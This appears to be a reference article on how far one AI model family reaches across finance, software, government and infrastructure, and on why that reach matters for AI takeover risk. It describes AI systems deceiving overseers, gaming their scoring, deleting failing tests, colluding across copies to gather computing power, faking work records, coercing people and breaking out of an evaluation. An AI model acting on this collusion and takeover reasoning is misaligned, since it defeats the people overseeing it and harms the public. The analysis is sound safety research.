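# The Reach of a Single Frontier Model Family Across Finance, Software, Government and Infrastructure

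## What a model family is and how it reaches many sectors

A model family is a set of AI models that one developer builds from shared weights, data and training methods. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all made up of large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Because one family can do many kinds of work, a bank, a software firm, a ministry and an electricity company may all use it, and their staff may know it only by the name of another company's product.

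This spread is hard to measure because the evidence of where a family is used is scattered across sales figures, surveys and official records. It also raises the safety question of whether an AI system with its own goals would gain more from the reach of one family than from the total amount of AI in use. Both the measurement and the safety question depend on what counts as "the same" AI.

### Version, family and developer

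The smallest useful unit is the model version, which is one particular set of trained weights. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to one fixed set of weights. Anthropic releases updated models under new identifiers. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, so a clerk in Leeds and a programmer in Osaka who both call claude-sonnet-4-6 are using the same model, even if they give it different instructions and tools. Small differences can still arise because Anthropic sometimes changes the systems around the weights, such as the safety filters and the software that routes requests.

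Each version of a model belongs to a family. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes Claude as a family and sorts its models into lines, so Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both fall under "opus". Older models stay on sale alongside newer ones, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* lists fifteen Claude models.

A successor model has its own weights, and what it inherits from its predecessor varies. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand through their technical reports and sorted the links into 13 kinds. Some links are direct, as when a developer fine-tunes a model by continuing to train from its existing weights. Others pass through training data. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3 partly on text that OLMo 2 had generated. Anthropic did something similar by accident when it trained an early version of Claude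 4 on Claude 3 outputs scraped from the web, and then found the model repeating Claude 3's hallucinations.

Hong and colleagues also found links between model families. The OLMo 3 team avoided depending directly on Meta's Llama models because of their licence, yet one of OLMo 3's training sets contains prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten several steps upstream. Outsiders can see far fewer of these links in commercial families. The map of OLMo 3, whose developers publish nearly everything, has 681 entries, while the maps of closed models are much smaller because their developers disclose so little.

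An estimate of reach can more than double depending on whether it counts users of one model, a model family or all of a developer's products. In an invented town, 100 organisations use AI, of which 20 run Claude Opus 5.5, 15 run the older Opus 5 and 10 run the cheaper Haiku 5.5. A defect found only in the weights of Opus 5.5 reaches 20 organisations, while one that came from training data shared by all three models can reach 45. If a government barred Anthropic from trading, this would affect those 45 plus anyone who relied on something else the company sells. Some developers do have more than one model family. Google, for example, makes Gemini and also the Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download.

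Researchers and regulators have defined the boundary of a model family differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's weights, not just its architecture or code. Under that rule, a successor trained from scratch does not count as derived from its predecessor.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so the European Commission had to define what counts as a single model. Its guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, say a model begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase of training on bulk data. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), it remains the same model after any later changes by the original developer, including fine-tuning.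 Another law firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, says that under the earlier draft of the guidelines, a second large pre-training run by the same company would produce a distinct model. Two Claude releases could therefore legally be one model or two, depending on training history that the developer may not publish.

The model family is the most useful unit to start with when studying a misaligned system, because whatever training instils in one model may also appear in others in the family. How often this happens has to be determined by experiment.

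### Five routes for one request

Suppose a hospital contracts manager wants to know which supplier agreements the hospital can end with thirty days' notice. Her question can reach Claude in at least five ways.

She can type it into Claude's own application. The request goes to Anthropic, the hospital pays Anthropic for the subscription, and the name Claude appears on the screen and in the accounts. But Anthropic also offers a mode of its desktop application that sends every request to a provider the customer chooses, such as Google Cloud, Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. An auditor who sees the Claude window in that mode knows which model family is in use but still has to ask which company is running it.

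The hospital's programmers can instead write software that calls Anthropic's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes a model identifier, so the hospital's code records which version it asked for, and this is usually the best record a buyer has.

The same programmers could send the question through a cloud reseller such as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which rents out models from many developers on a service called Amazon Bedrock. The model's identifier only gains the prefix "anthropic.", but the charge appears on the hospital's AWS bill, so the finance department sees spending on AWS even though the engineers know they are using Claude. AWS promotes a sister service, Claude Platform on AWS, by promising customers "no separate invoices, vendor contracts, or billing accounts to manage".

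OpenAI's models came to Amazon's cloud, AWS, later. Until April 2026, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft required developers to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for most OpenAI services. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that Amazon began offering GPT-5.4 in preview a day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced revised terms. Amazon charges the same prices as OpenAI for the later GPT-5.6 models and counts the spending toward customers' existing AWS commitments (Amazon, 2026), so companies with unspent commitments have a reason to buy through AWS. A count based on model developers' own customer lists may miss some of the sales made through cloud providers.

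The hospital may also buy finished software with a model inside, and the vendor's notices may not name that model. ContractSafe, which sells online contract management, published *Sub-processor Notice (Amazon Bedrock) Answers to Frequently Asked Questions (“FAQs”)* (2024) to tell customers that Amazon Bedrock would be a sub-processor, an outside company that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf. The notice names no model or developer. Salt Security's *Notification of Expanded Use of AWS as Subprocessor FAQ* (2025) gives slightly more detail. Salt, which sells security software, assured customers that AWS would not share their data with model providers "such as AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI, and others", but did not identify the one whose model it uses. Customers can learn from either notice that they depend on AWS, but not which model family they depend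 on. This is hidden dependence, meaning reliance on a model that arrives inside another company's product or through a cloud reseller. Two notices can show how it arises but not how common it is, and a vendor may name the model in other documents.

Microsoft is more open about the models in its office software. It uses Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and its other office programs, and promises an on-screen indicator when Claude is in use. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers from January 2026, so an organisation could start using a second model family without anyone there choosing it. In the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, an administrator has to turn Claude on, after which Microsoft lets Copilot use Anthropic's models by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft did not offer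 Claude in its government clouds because the models there lacked the necessary US security certification.

Finally, the manager's question might go to a model someone has made from Claude or GPT. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data. In this arrangement, the developer supplies the base model and the computing power for fine-tuning, and the downstream firm sells the result as an online service under its own brand. The developer therefore knows about the relationship even when the end customer does not.

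Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, can leave no such trail. The new model has its own weights and name, can run on hardware that the original developer never sees, and may bring that developer no payment. EU rules will seldom reveal these adaptations either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning never reaches that threshold.

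No one in these chains necessarily sees the whole chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that model providers, application developers and users each control some components and may have no view of the others. The hospital knows its vendor but may not know which model the vendor uses. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock without sharing customer data with Anthropic, Anthropic cannot read the requests its model is answering.

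### The model, the seller and the cloud

The model that does the work, the company that sells it, and the cloud that runs it are distinct even within one model family, as Anthropic's descriptions of its arrangements with AWS and Microsoft show. Public discussion of "dependence on AI companies" often treats the three as one.

| How the customer buys Claude | Who sends the bill | Who runs the model | Who processes the prompts |
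|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic, on Azure hardware | Anthropic |

"Seller" can refer to two different companies here. Under the terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs the model and collects the money. It can also be hard to tell which cloud handles a customer's data. AWS tells customers of Claude Platform on AWS that Anthropic processes their data outside AWS, but according to Anthropic's documentation, this can happen only for workspaces created before 18 September 2026.

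The layers fail in different ways. A hospital that buys Claude through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS draws on separate pools of computing capacity, and Anthropic suggests switching between them when one has problems. Switching protects the hospital from a shortage at one service, but not from a flaw in the weights, which are the same at both. A bank that uses Claude and GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock has two model families but depends on one cloud. GPT-6 Astra became generally available there on 8 September 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An office that buys only from Microsoft may use several families through a single seller. Vendor concentration, the degree to which many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, is therefore a poor measure of any family's reach. A survey that asks firms to name their AI supplier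 will collect a mixture of developers, clouds and software companies.

### Terms for measuring reach

A model family's footprint is the work it does across all sectors, weighted by how much that work matters and how much authority the model has in it. A family that writes a million birthday greetings may have a smaller footprint than one that settles ten thousand insurance claims. Total AI adoption is the work of all AI systems, whoever made them. If each shop on a high street has a chatbot from a different developer, adoption there is complete, but no family has much of a footprint.

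Authority is the share of a model's work that takes effect without a person approving it. An email assistant has no authority over replies if it only drafts them for its user to send, and full authority over them if it sends them all itself. Most office uses presumably fall in between. A single setting can change a model's authority even when the number of users stays the same.

Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply a user can replace one model with another. A student who dislikes one chatbot can open a rival's website in a minute, but a clinic whose appointment system has a built-in model must either wait for the vendor to replace the model or change systems. Low substitutability makes a model family's footprint last longer, because users may keep a model they have begun to distrust.

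A misaligned AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a coding assistant that is asked to repair a program but instead deletes the failing tests so that the program appears to work. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition. In a board game about property, a player has this advantage when they own so much of the board that the others would lose even if they pooled their money. The holder can be something other than a person or a state, so writers on AI safety apply the term to AI systems.

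### Shared models in the *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that these applications affect billions of people in total. When one model powers many applications, a single fault or vulnerability in it can affect all of them and cause harm in several sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues call such models "single points of failure". Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, helped to prepare the report, which is a review of research.

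They add that use across sectors makes a model harder to oversee. Developers and regulators struggle to track everything a model supports, so they cannot test it fully before release, and fixing it after release disrupts the organisations that rely on it.

The passage is short and does not name any model family or give a figure for any family's share of a sector. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a section on the subject and noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. In discussing shared models, both editions mainly cover the errors that a defective component produces wherever it is installed. A system that pursued its own goal in many places would be a different danger, and the 2026 edition covers loss of control in a separate chapter.

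Bengio and colleagues also note that models that different companies developed separately seem to process information in similar ways in some respects, and may therefore share vulnerabilities. To the extent that they do, counting by family misses some shared risk, and a hospital that replaces Claude with GPT keeps part of the risk it had before.

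## Why one family's reach might matter more than total AI adoption

A defective model inside many products harms each of them separately. A misaligned system in the same position could also combine what its copies control, so that a copy in one organisation helps a copy in another. The case for measuring AI by family, instead of by total adoption, depends on that possibility. It has three steps:

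1. A misaligned system gains power only from deployments that would act toward its ends. Other AI adds nothing to its power, however many people use it.
2. Copies of one model are the likeliest to act toward the same ends, because they have the same weights and therefore share any goals that training produced.
3. The footprint of its own family is therefore the best guide to how much power a misaligned system could gather.

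Suppose a port uses AI to schedule its cranes, screen its cargo and pay its hauliers. If copies of one model do all three jobs and that model secretly pursues computing power, the scheduling copy can have an undeclared container of chips unloaded, the screening copy can clear it and the payments copy can pay a haulier to collect it. If three unrelated models do the work, the port uses just as much AI, but the screening model has no reason to let the container through.

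The claim that copies of a model would act together needs the most support. Copies may have the same goals, and each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place, so they might act together without exchanging messages. But identical weights do not guarantee identical goals. If each copy pursues a high score on its own task, a copy bargaining for a landlord and a copy bargaining for a tenant are opponents. The claim is even weaker for successor models, whose weights differ.

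### Scenarios built on copies of one model

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a single model called Alex. People score Alex's work on many kinds of task, and training pushes Alex toward whatever scores well. Because people sometimes misjudge the work, deceiving them sometimes scores better than honesty. Alex understands how its training works, so it learns to look safe at all times and to deceive only when that raises its score.

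Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies design better chips, improve their own software and earn money, so Magma can run even more of them. Soon the staff can no longer follow the details and can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. At that point, Cotra argues, Alex would get higher scores by taking control of the scoring than by continuing to please the people who do it. She expects much the same outcome if Alex has some other goal, since most goals are easier to pursue without human control.

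Every copy of Alex comes from the same training, and Cotra treats the copies as one party, an "Alex civilization". Her argument assumes that companies race ahead, that this kind of training keeps working at larger scales, and that Magma takes only basic precautions. She calls the exact scenario very unlikely and expects models to be more specialised in practice. She chose a single model to make the argument easier to follow, so her scenario illustrates what one family could do with many copies but is not evidence that one family will dominate.

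In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI could run. He assumed that training the first AI with human-level skills at remote work would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running it would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky used this to argue that AI could overpower humanity through numbers and resources, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person.

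His figures describe one system, but his conclusion does not depend on there being only one. He considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, which might produce a balance of power, and replies, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This total-adoption view follows from his premise that AI systems coordinate with each other against people, though he sets aside whether they would. If every system takes the same side, it doesn't matter which family each belongs to. The choice between measuring total adoption and measuring one family's reach therefore depends largely on whether one accepts that premise.

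### Whether different families would act together

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding, meaning secretly cooperating against their users. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

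| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few need to take part | many need to take part |
| Defectors | the plan survives without some of them | one defector ruins the plan |
| Similarity | they share histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | any two can exchange information | information passes through a few narrow channels |
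| Decisions | they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | they decide once and see little |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know these circumstances | they lack knowledge of the wider situation |

Drexler proposes deliberately creating conditions that make collusion harder. Several different systems would suggest answers to a question, and others, trained to find fault, would examine them. A deceptive answer would get through only if every critic kept quiet about it. Each system would see only the information its task required. The same fixed model would handle each new problem with no memory of the last one, so it could not build up trust with its accomplices. Drexler has stressed that his argument does not assume the systems have limited intelligence.

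His table partly supports the claim about copies, since models with the same weights are as similar as any two systems can be. If copies reliably make the same decision, a million of them may also count as one participant. But similarity is only one of his conditions. Copies in a hospital and a bank may have no way to communicate and no information about each other's actions. Even a single family could be hard to unite if its users kept the copies apart.

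However, Drexler is describing systems that someone has arranged to check each other, and nobody arranges the AI in an economy this way. A bank, a hospital and a port each choose their own software, and Karnofsky points out that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. Drexler gives good reasons to think that varied systems need not collude, but he does not show that they will not collude when nobody has designed the safeguards.

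The opposing argument is that systems with different goals can still gain by cooperating. Suppose two model families have unrelated goals, and each values full control of the world at 1 and being shut down at 0. If they took over together and tossed a coin for control, each would expect a value of 0.5, which is better than shutdown. They would have nothing to gain only if their goals were close to exact opposites, so that each counted the other's victory as a loss.

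The risk of failure makes such an alliance less attractive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the joint attempt has a 40% chance of success. It is then worth only 0.2 to each family, because a coin toss would decide which one achieves its goal. If people offer any system that exposes the plot a reward it values at 0.3, both families would do better by exposing it, and each would have to worry that the other would do so first. Two copies with a shared goal don't need to toss a coin, because either copy's victory serves both. The same attempt is worth 0.4 to each copy, which is more than the reward, so they would still cooperate.

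Greater capability might narrow that difference. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, suggests that AI systems may exchange their internal representations directly, without reducing a complicated idea to a word. Negotiations that people now abandon as too slow, such as agreeing a price for the use of a photograph, might also take them only seconds. The post acknowledges that these are guesses. If they are right, different families could more easily make bargains and check that the others were keeping them. Cooperation across families is therefore best treated as a matter of degree.

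### A formula for effective reach

A simple formula can express the range of possibilities between the two views. It is this reference's own, and none of the works discussed here uses it. A family's effective reach is its own footprint plus the part of other families' footprints that would act toward the same end:

E_f = sum over all families g of (k_fg × F_g)

Here F_g is the footprint of family g, and k_fg is the share of g's deployments, from 0 to 1, that would act toward family f's end. The sum includes f itself. If a family with 20 units of work could count on all of its own deployments and a quarter of a rival's 40 units, its effective reach would be 20 + 10 = 30.

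Suppose two worlds each contain 60 units of AI work. In the uneven world, one family does 45 units and five others do 3 each. In the even world, six families do 10 each. Assume every deployment in a family acts toward the same end, so k is 1 within a family, and k has the same value between every pair of families. The table shows the largest effective reach of any family.

| k between families | Uneven world (45, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | Even world (10 each) |
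|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

When k is 0.5, the largest family in the uneven world adds half of the other 15 units to its own 45, which makes 52.5. A family in the even world adds half of the other 50 units to its own 10, which makes 35. In general, the gap between the worlds is 35 × (1 − k), so it shrinks steadily as families become more likely to act together, and at k = 1 only total adoption matters.

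Total adoption and the largest reach can also move in opposite directions. If every footprint in the even world doubles, six families do 20 units each and the total is 120. If families never act together, the largest reach there is 20, compared with 45 in the uneven world, which has half as much AI. The doubled even world has the larger reach only when k is above about 0.29. Below that level, a government that tracked only total adoption would worry more about the doubled even world, even though the uneven world has the larger reach.

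The value of k depends on the goal. For example, different families might all resist a general ban on AI, while only one would help a particular model avoid retirement. k can also differ by direction, since one family might be good at persuading others but hard to persuade itself. A small family can have a long reach. In the uneven world with k at 0.5, a family with a footprint of 3 has an effective reach of 3 + 28.5 = 31.5.

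Setting k to 1 within a family is generous. If a hidden goal arose only in the newest model, and that model did 15 of the family's 45 units, the reach would be 15 unless the older models joined in. Also, k measures only coordinated action, in which several systems work toward the same end. Correlated failure, in which systems go wrong on the same inputs or at the same time more often than they would if they were independent, is a separate matter. For example, two models can misread the same blurred invoice without either helping the other. A measured similarity between models is therefore at most a clue to k.

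### Problems with adding up footprints

The formula adds up a family's roles, but control often depends on holding certain roles together. Suppose that large payments at a firm need two approvals. A family that gives both approvals at 50 firms can release money at all of them, while a family that gives only one at each of 100 firms cannot release any by itself. The formula assigns them the same footprint because each gives 100 approvals. Sometimes extra copies of a model add almost nothing, as when ten copies read a customer database that one could have duplicated alone.

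One important system may also matter more than many minor ones. A model family can do more harm by controlling the valves of a city's water supply than by taking bookings for a thousand restaurants, because that one installation can threaten the whole city. A footprint is supposed to account for this by weighting work by its importance, but the result then depends largely on the weights an analyst chooses, such as 5,000 for the waterworks and 1 for each restaurant. Listing the critical installations separately would be more informative than including them in a total.

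Other families may also resist a misaligned system. A bank's fraud detector from one developer might stop a payment that another developer's agent was trying to steal. A negative k can represent this resistance. If k between families is −0.2, a fifth of the other families' weight is subtracted from the misaligned family's reach. The largest reach then falls to 42 in the uneven world and to zero in the even world. In that case, a mixture of families would protect people through this resistance as well as by dividing the AI into smaller groups.

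Some theory supports this hope. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a *PNAS Nexus* paper whose senior author is Hector Zenil. Zenil and his colleagues argue mathematically that nobody can guarantee the perfect alignment of a sufficiently general AI, and that varied agents can influence one another without central control. But influence can make behaviour worse as well as better, so variety alone does not determine the sign of k.

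Cotra suggests in a footnote that if several models are nearly as capable as Alex, people could supervise it using those models, which might do this better than people can. She doubts that this would be simple to arrange or that there would be much time to try it. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the existing systems must be aligned well enough for people to rely on them, and that defence must not be much harder than attack. A rival family that shares neither our aims nor the misaligned system's may not intervene.

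Families can also only check one another if they can see each other's work. Suppose the six families in the even world each control a different sector, so that one runs all the power stations and another all the hospitals. None of them would see what the others are doing. If the families instead shared each sector, a misaligned family would control only a sixth of the power stations and would work alongside rivals that could notice something odd. The formula gives every family a footprint of 10 in both arrangements.

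### Power that no customer granted

A more basic objection is that a capable system would expand beyond the access its customers granted. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could find security flaws in the servers they run on and produce false records of useful work while pursuing their own plans. They could also recruit people through payment, persuasion or threats, and have those people rent more servers.

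Low adoption may even make it easier for an escaped AI system to get computing power. If people limited human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, there would be plenty of spare capacity and few other AI systems competing for it. Karnofsky credits the researcher Carl Shulman with comparing such a world to dry tinder waiting for a spark. In this scenario, both total AI adoption and each model family's reach would be low just before the danger became acute.

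AI systems have already gained access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A summary on Cotra's page on the forum LessWrong describes an investigation of the agents' behaviour by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Breaking into one company is far short of holding servers securely against the world's governments, but it shows that customers' permissions don't reliably limit what AI systems can access.

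A system might also gain more power from working inside its developer than from any number of customers. In Cotra's scenario, the copies of Alex become powerful by doing research for their developer, Magma, and Magma's customers play little part. Unlike work in a shop or a hospital, work inside the developer can improve the next version of the system and increase the number of copies, so the family's power grows from its own output. A model that few outsiders buy could therefore be in a stronger position than a popular rival if its developer lets it write the training software and manage the computers.

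A measure of a model family's reach should also count the developer as an organisation that uses the family, and give its internal use a heavy weight. The family is still a sensible unit, since the developer may use the same model internally that it sells to customers. Access that a system might steal is harder to include because nobody can record it in advance. A large footprint should still help a system that needs accounts, money and people who trust it, because it would have less to steal. The access customers have granted is a fair guide to the power of a less capable system, such as one that can barely break into a neglected server, but if a system could take over a data centre at will, the security of the world's computers would matter more than any count of users.

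### Losing control without an opponent

The arguments so far concern an AI that pursues power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even without one, incremental progress in AI could end in catastrophe as people lose influence over the systems that society depends on. Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, because each firm or government office that replaces people with AI may have a good reason to do so.

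*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which more capable AI leads to wider use, wider use displaces people from paid work, and people who cannot earn can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies this as a risk that involves many agents and that no single agent or event causes. According to the paper, much of the protection would therefore come from managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met, rather than from repairing any particular model.

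Total adoption is the better measure here. If a town's employers replaced every worker with AI, each buying from a different developer, no model family would have much reach and no system would have plotted against anyone, but the townspeople would lose their wages and, with them, most of their ability to bargain. Replacing one large family with sixty small ones would not restore those wages. Kulveit and colleagues accordingly call for international coordination and major changes in society, as well as regulation and research, to prevent such an outcome.

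*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit and colleagues', observes that these scenarios all assume AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose power. If progress stalled, or if people responded to their losses by restricting AI, the loss of power might stop before it became permanent.

The per-family measure concerns whether a misaligned system could prevail over everyone else, so gradual disempowerment does not refute it. Unrelated systems that happen to displace people do not together hold a decisive strategic advantage. But people could lose control of their future without any system prevailing, and a low effective reach for every family would not rule that out. The two dangers can also worsen each other. A society that had already handed most of its work to AI would find it harder to resist a family whose systems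 then began to act together.

### What the debate on monoculture covers

Researchers studied shared algorithms before large language models became common, mostly under the name "algorithmic monoculture". It means that everyone uses the same algorithm to make a certain kind of decision, as when all employers rank job applicants with one program. The opposite is polyculture, in which employers use different programs. The terms come from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop planted in every field.

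Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that such sharing can make everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm is better. Brian Hedden and Raghavan describe the result in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each firm can use its own private algorithm or a more accurate public one. For any level of private accuracy, there is some higher level of public accuracy at which both firms will choose the public algorithm but hire weaker candidates on average than if both had used their own.

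In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, three people apply to the two firms, and only one is outstanding. Half of the time, each private algorithm ranks that person first, and otherwise it orders the applicants randomly. The public algorithm ranks that person first 65% of the time and otherwise orders the applicants randomly too.

If both firms use the public algorithm, they miss the outstanding applicant whenever it ranks that person last, which happens 11.7% of the time. If both use private algorithms, the second firm has an independent chance to spot the applicant if the first firm doesn't, and they both miss the applicant 8.3% of the time. But each firm improves its chances by switching to the public algorithm, whichever algorithm its competitor uses. Both therefore switch, and each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant falls from 45.8% to 44.2%.

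Hedden and Raghavan think the harm from sharing an algorithm is usually modest. Real algorithms learn from overlapping data, so firms using different ones would produce fewer independent evaluations than in the models. Firms can also gain by finding good applicants whom a shared algorithm overlooks. Another option is to share an ensemble, which averages the scores of many algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, the ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

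Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture discourages exploration. If the best restaurant in a city has an unlucky first week and everyone reads the same reviews, diners may never go back to find out how good it is. Another group may discover it if diners are split into groups that do not share reviews. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the shared system is more likely to misidentify the better of two options. They add that large online platforms already reduce this problem by deliberately trying out uncertain options.

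Other critics fear exclusion, since an applicant ranked low by a shared algorithm could be turned away everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. In the earlier example of three applicants and two firms, if all rankings are equally likely, a given applicant ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings with a shared algorithm. With separate algorithms, the same applicant ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one third in both cases. They limit the conclusion to settings like hiring, where each job goes to one person and each person takes one job, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

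These results concern how well firms hire and whether applicants are treated fairly. They don't settle the question of power, because the modelled algorithms rank applicants but have no goals of their own. Suppose instead that one misaligned system chooses staff for every company in a country. When two applicants are almost equally good, it picks the one more likely to give AI systems wide permissions. The number of people without jobs stays the same, and the average quality of hires barely falls. A study of accuracy or exclusion would find almost nothing wrong, even though the system was filling the country's offices with people inclined to help it.

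Better accuracy might even increase the danger, because a firm that has seen a model make good decisions has a reason to stop checking them and give the model more authority. Combining many algorithms in an ensemble can preserve the accuracy that comes from variety, but every decision then passes through the program that combines them. A misaligned system that controlled that program could overrule all the algorithms.

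## Sales figures, buyer surveys and traces in software

The formula for effective reach requires a footprint for each model family, but nobody measures footprints directly. Investors, payment companies and the models' developers count money, customers and requests. The largest family differs between their counts, mainly because the counts cover different buyers.

### Two surveys with different leaders

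The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic earned 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Seven weeks later, a survey from Andreessen Horowitz, a rival venture capital firm, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

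A research firm working with Menlo asked 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 how much of their AI work each model handled. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's application and checked them against published financial results. The estimate covers only payments for model APIs, which let other software call a model. Menlo counts subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise as applications. It estimates that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $12.5 billion on model APIs, so Anthropic's 40% share applies to about a third of that spending.

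Wang and her colleagues surveyed 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and most were multinationals. The survey left out startups that make AI coding tools, which are some of the heaviest users of Claude. Citing VentureBeat, Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) attributes about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion annualised revenue in 2025 to two coding tools, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and one made by the startup Cursor.

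An invented market shows how both estimates could be right. Suppose businesses spend $100 on models, divided as follows:

| Buyers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large established companies | $22 | $8 | $10 | $40 |
| AI startups | $5 | $32 | $23 | $60 |
| All buyers | $27 | $40 | $33 | $100 |

A survey of the established companies would give OpenAI 55% of spending, while a survey of all buyers would give it 27% and put Anthropic first. The example shows only that the two results are compatible. Other differences may explain part of the real gap. For example, Menlo's survey covered only the United States, while Andreessen Horowitz also surveyed companies in Canada, Europe, Asia and Australia.

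Each firm also owns part of the company it ranks first. Menlo marks Anthropic as one of its investments, and TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo has put money into several of Anthropic's funding rounds. Wang and colleagues disclose near the start that "we are investors in OpenAI". An investor can get a flattering result just by choosing whom to ask and what to count, without altering any answers. Findings that go against a sponsor's interest therefore deserve more trust. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic had gained more ground among large companies since May 2025 than any other leading developer, partly at OpenAI's expense.

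Menlo's own series shows the same trend, with Anthropic at 12% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 32% in mid-2025. The mid-2025 figures, from a press release reproduced in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), put OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. That edition surveyed only 150 technical leaders, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), and Heise's *Changing of the guard* notes that it included financially successful AI startups. Changes in the sample could explain some of the difference between editions.

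Estimates of the total market size differ far more than estimates of shares. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025 and finds that the largest is 40 times the smallest. Menlo's $37 billion covers spending by US companies, whereas the disclosed annualised sales of AI vendors worldwide add up to $100–135 billion. A developer's share of "the AI market" is therefore hard to interpret unless the source defines that market.

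A model family's share of the whole market can also hide its position in a single sector. Menlo put 2025 spending on AI coding tools at $4 billion and on AI applications for government at $350 million, less than 2% of the $19 billion spent on all AI applications. A family that did all of the government work, which could include deciding who gets a visa or a pension, would add less than two percentage points to its share of application spending by doing so.

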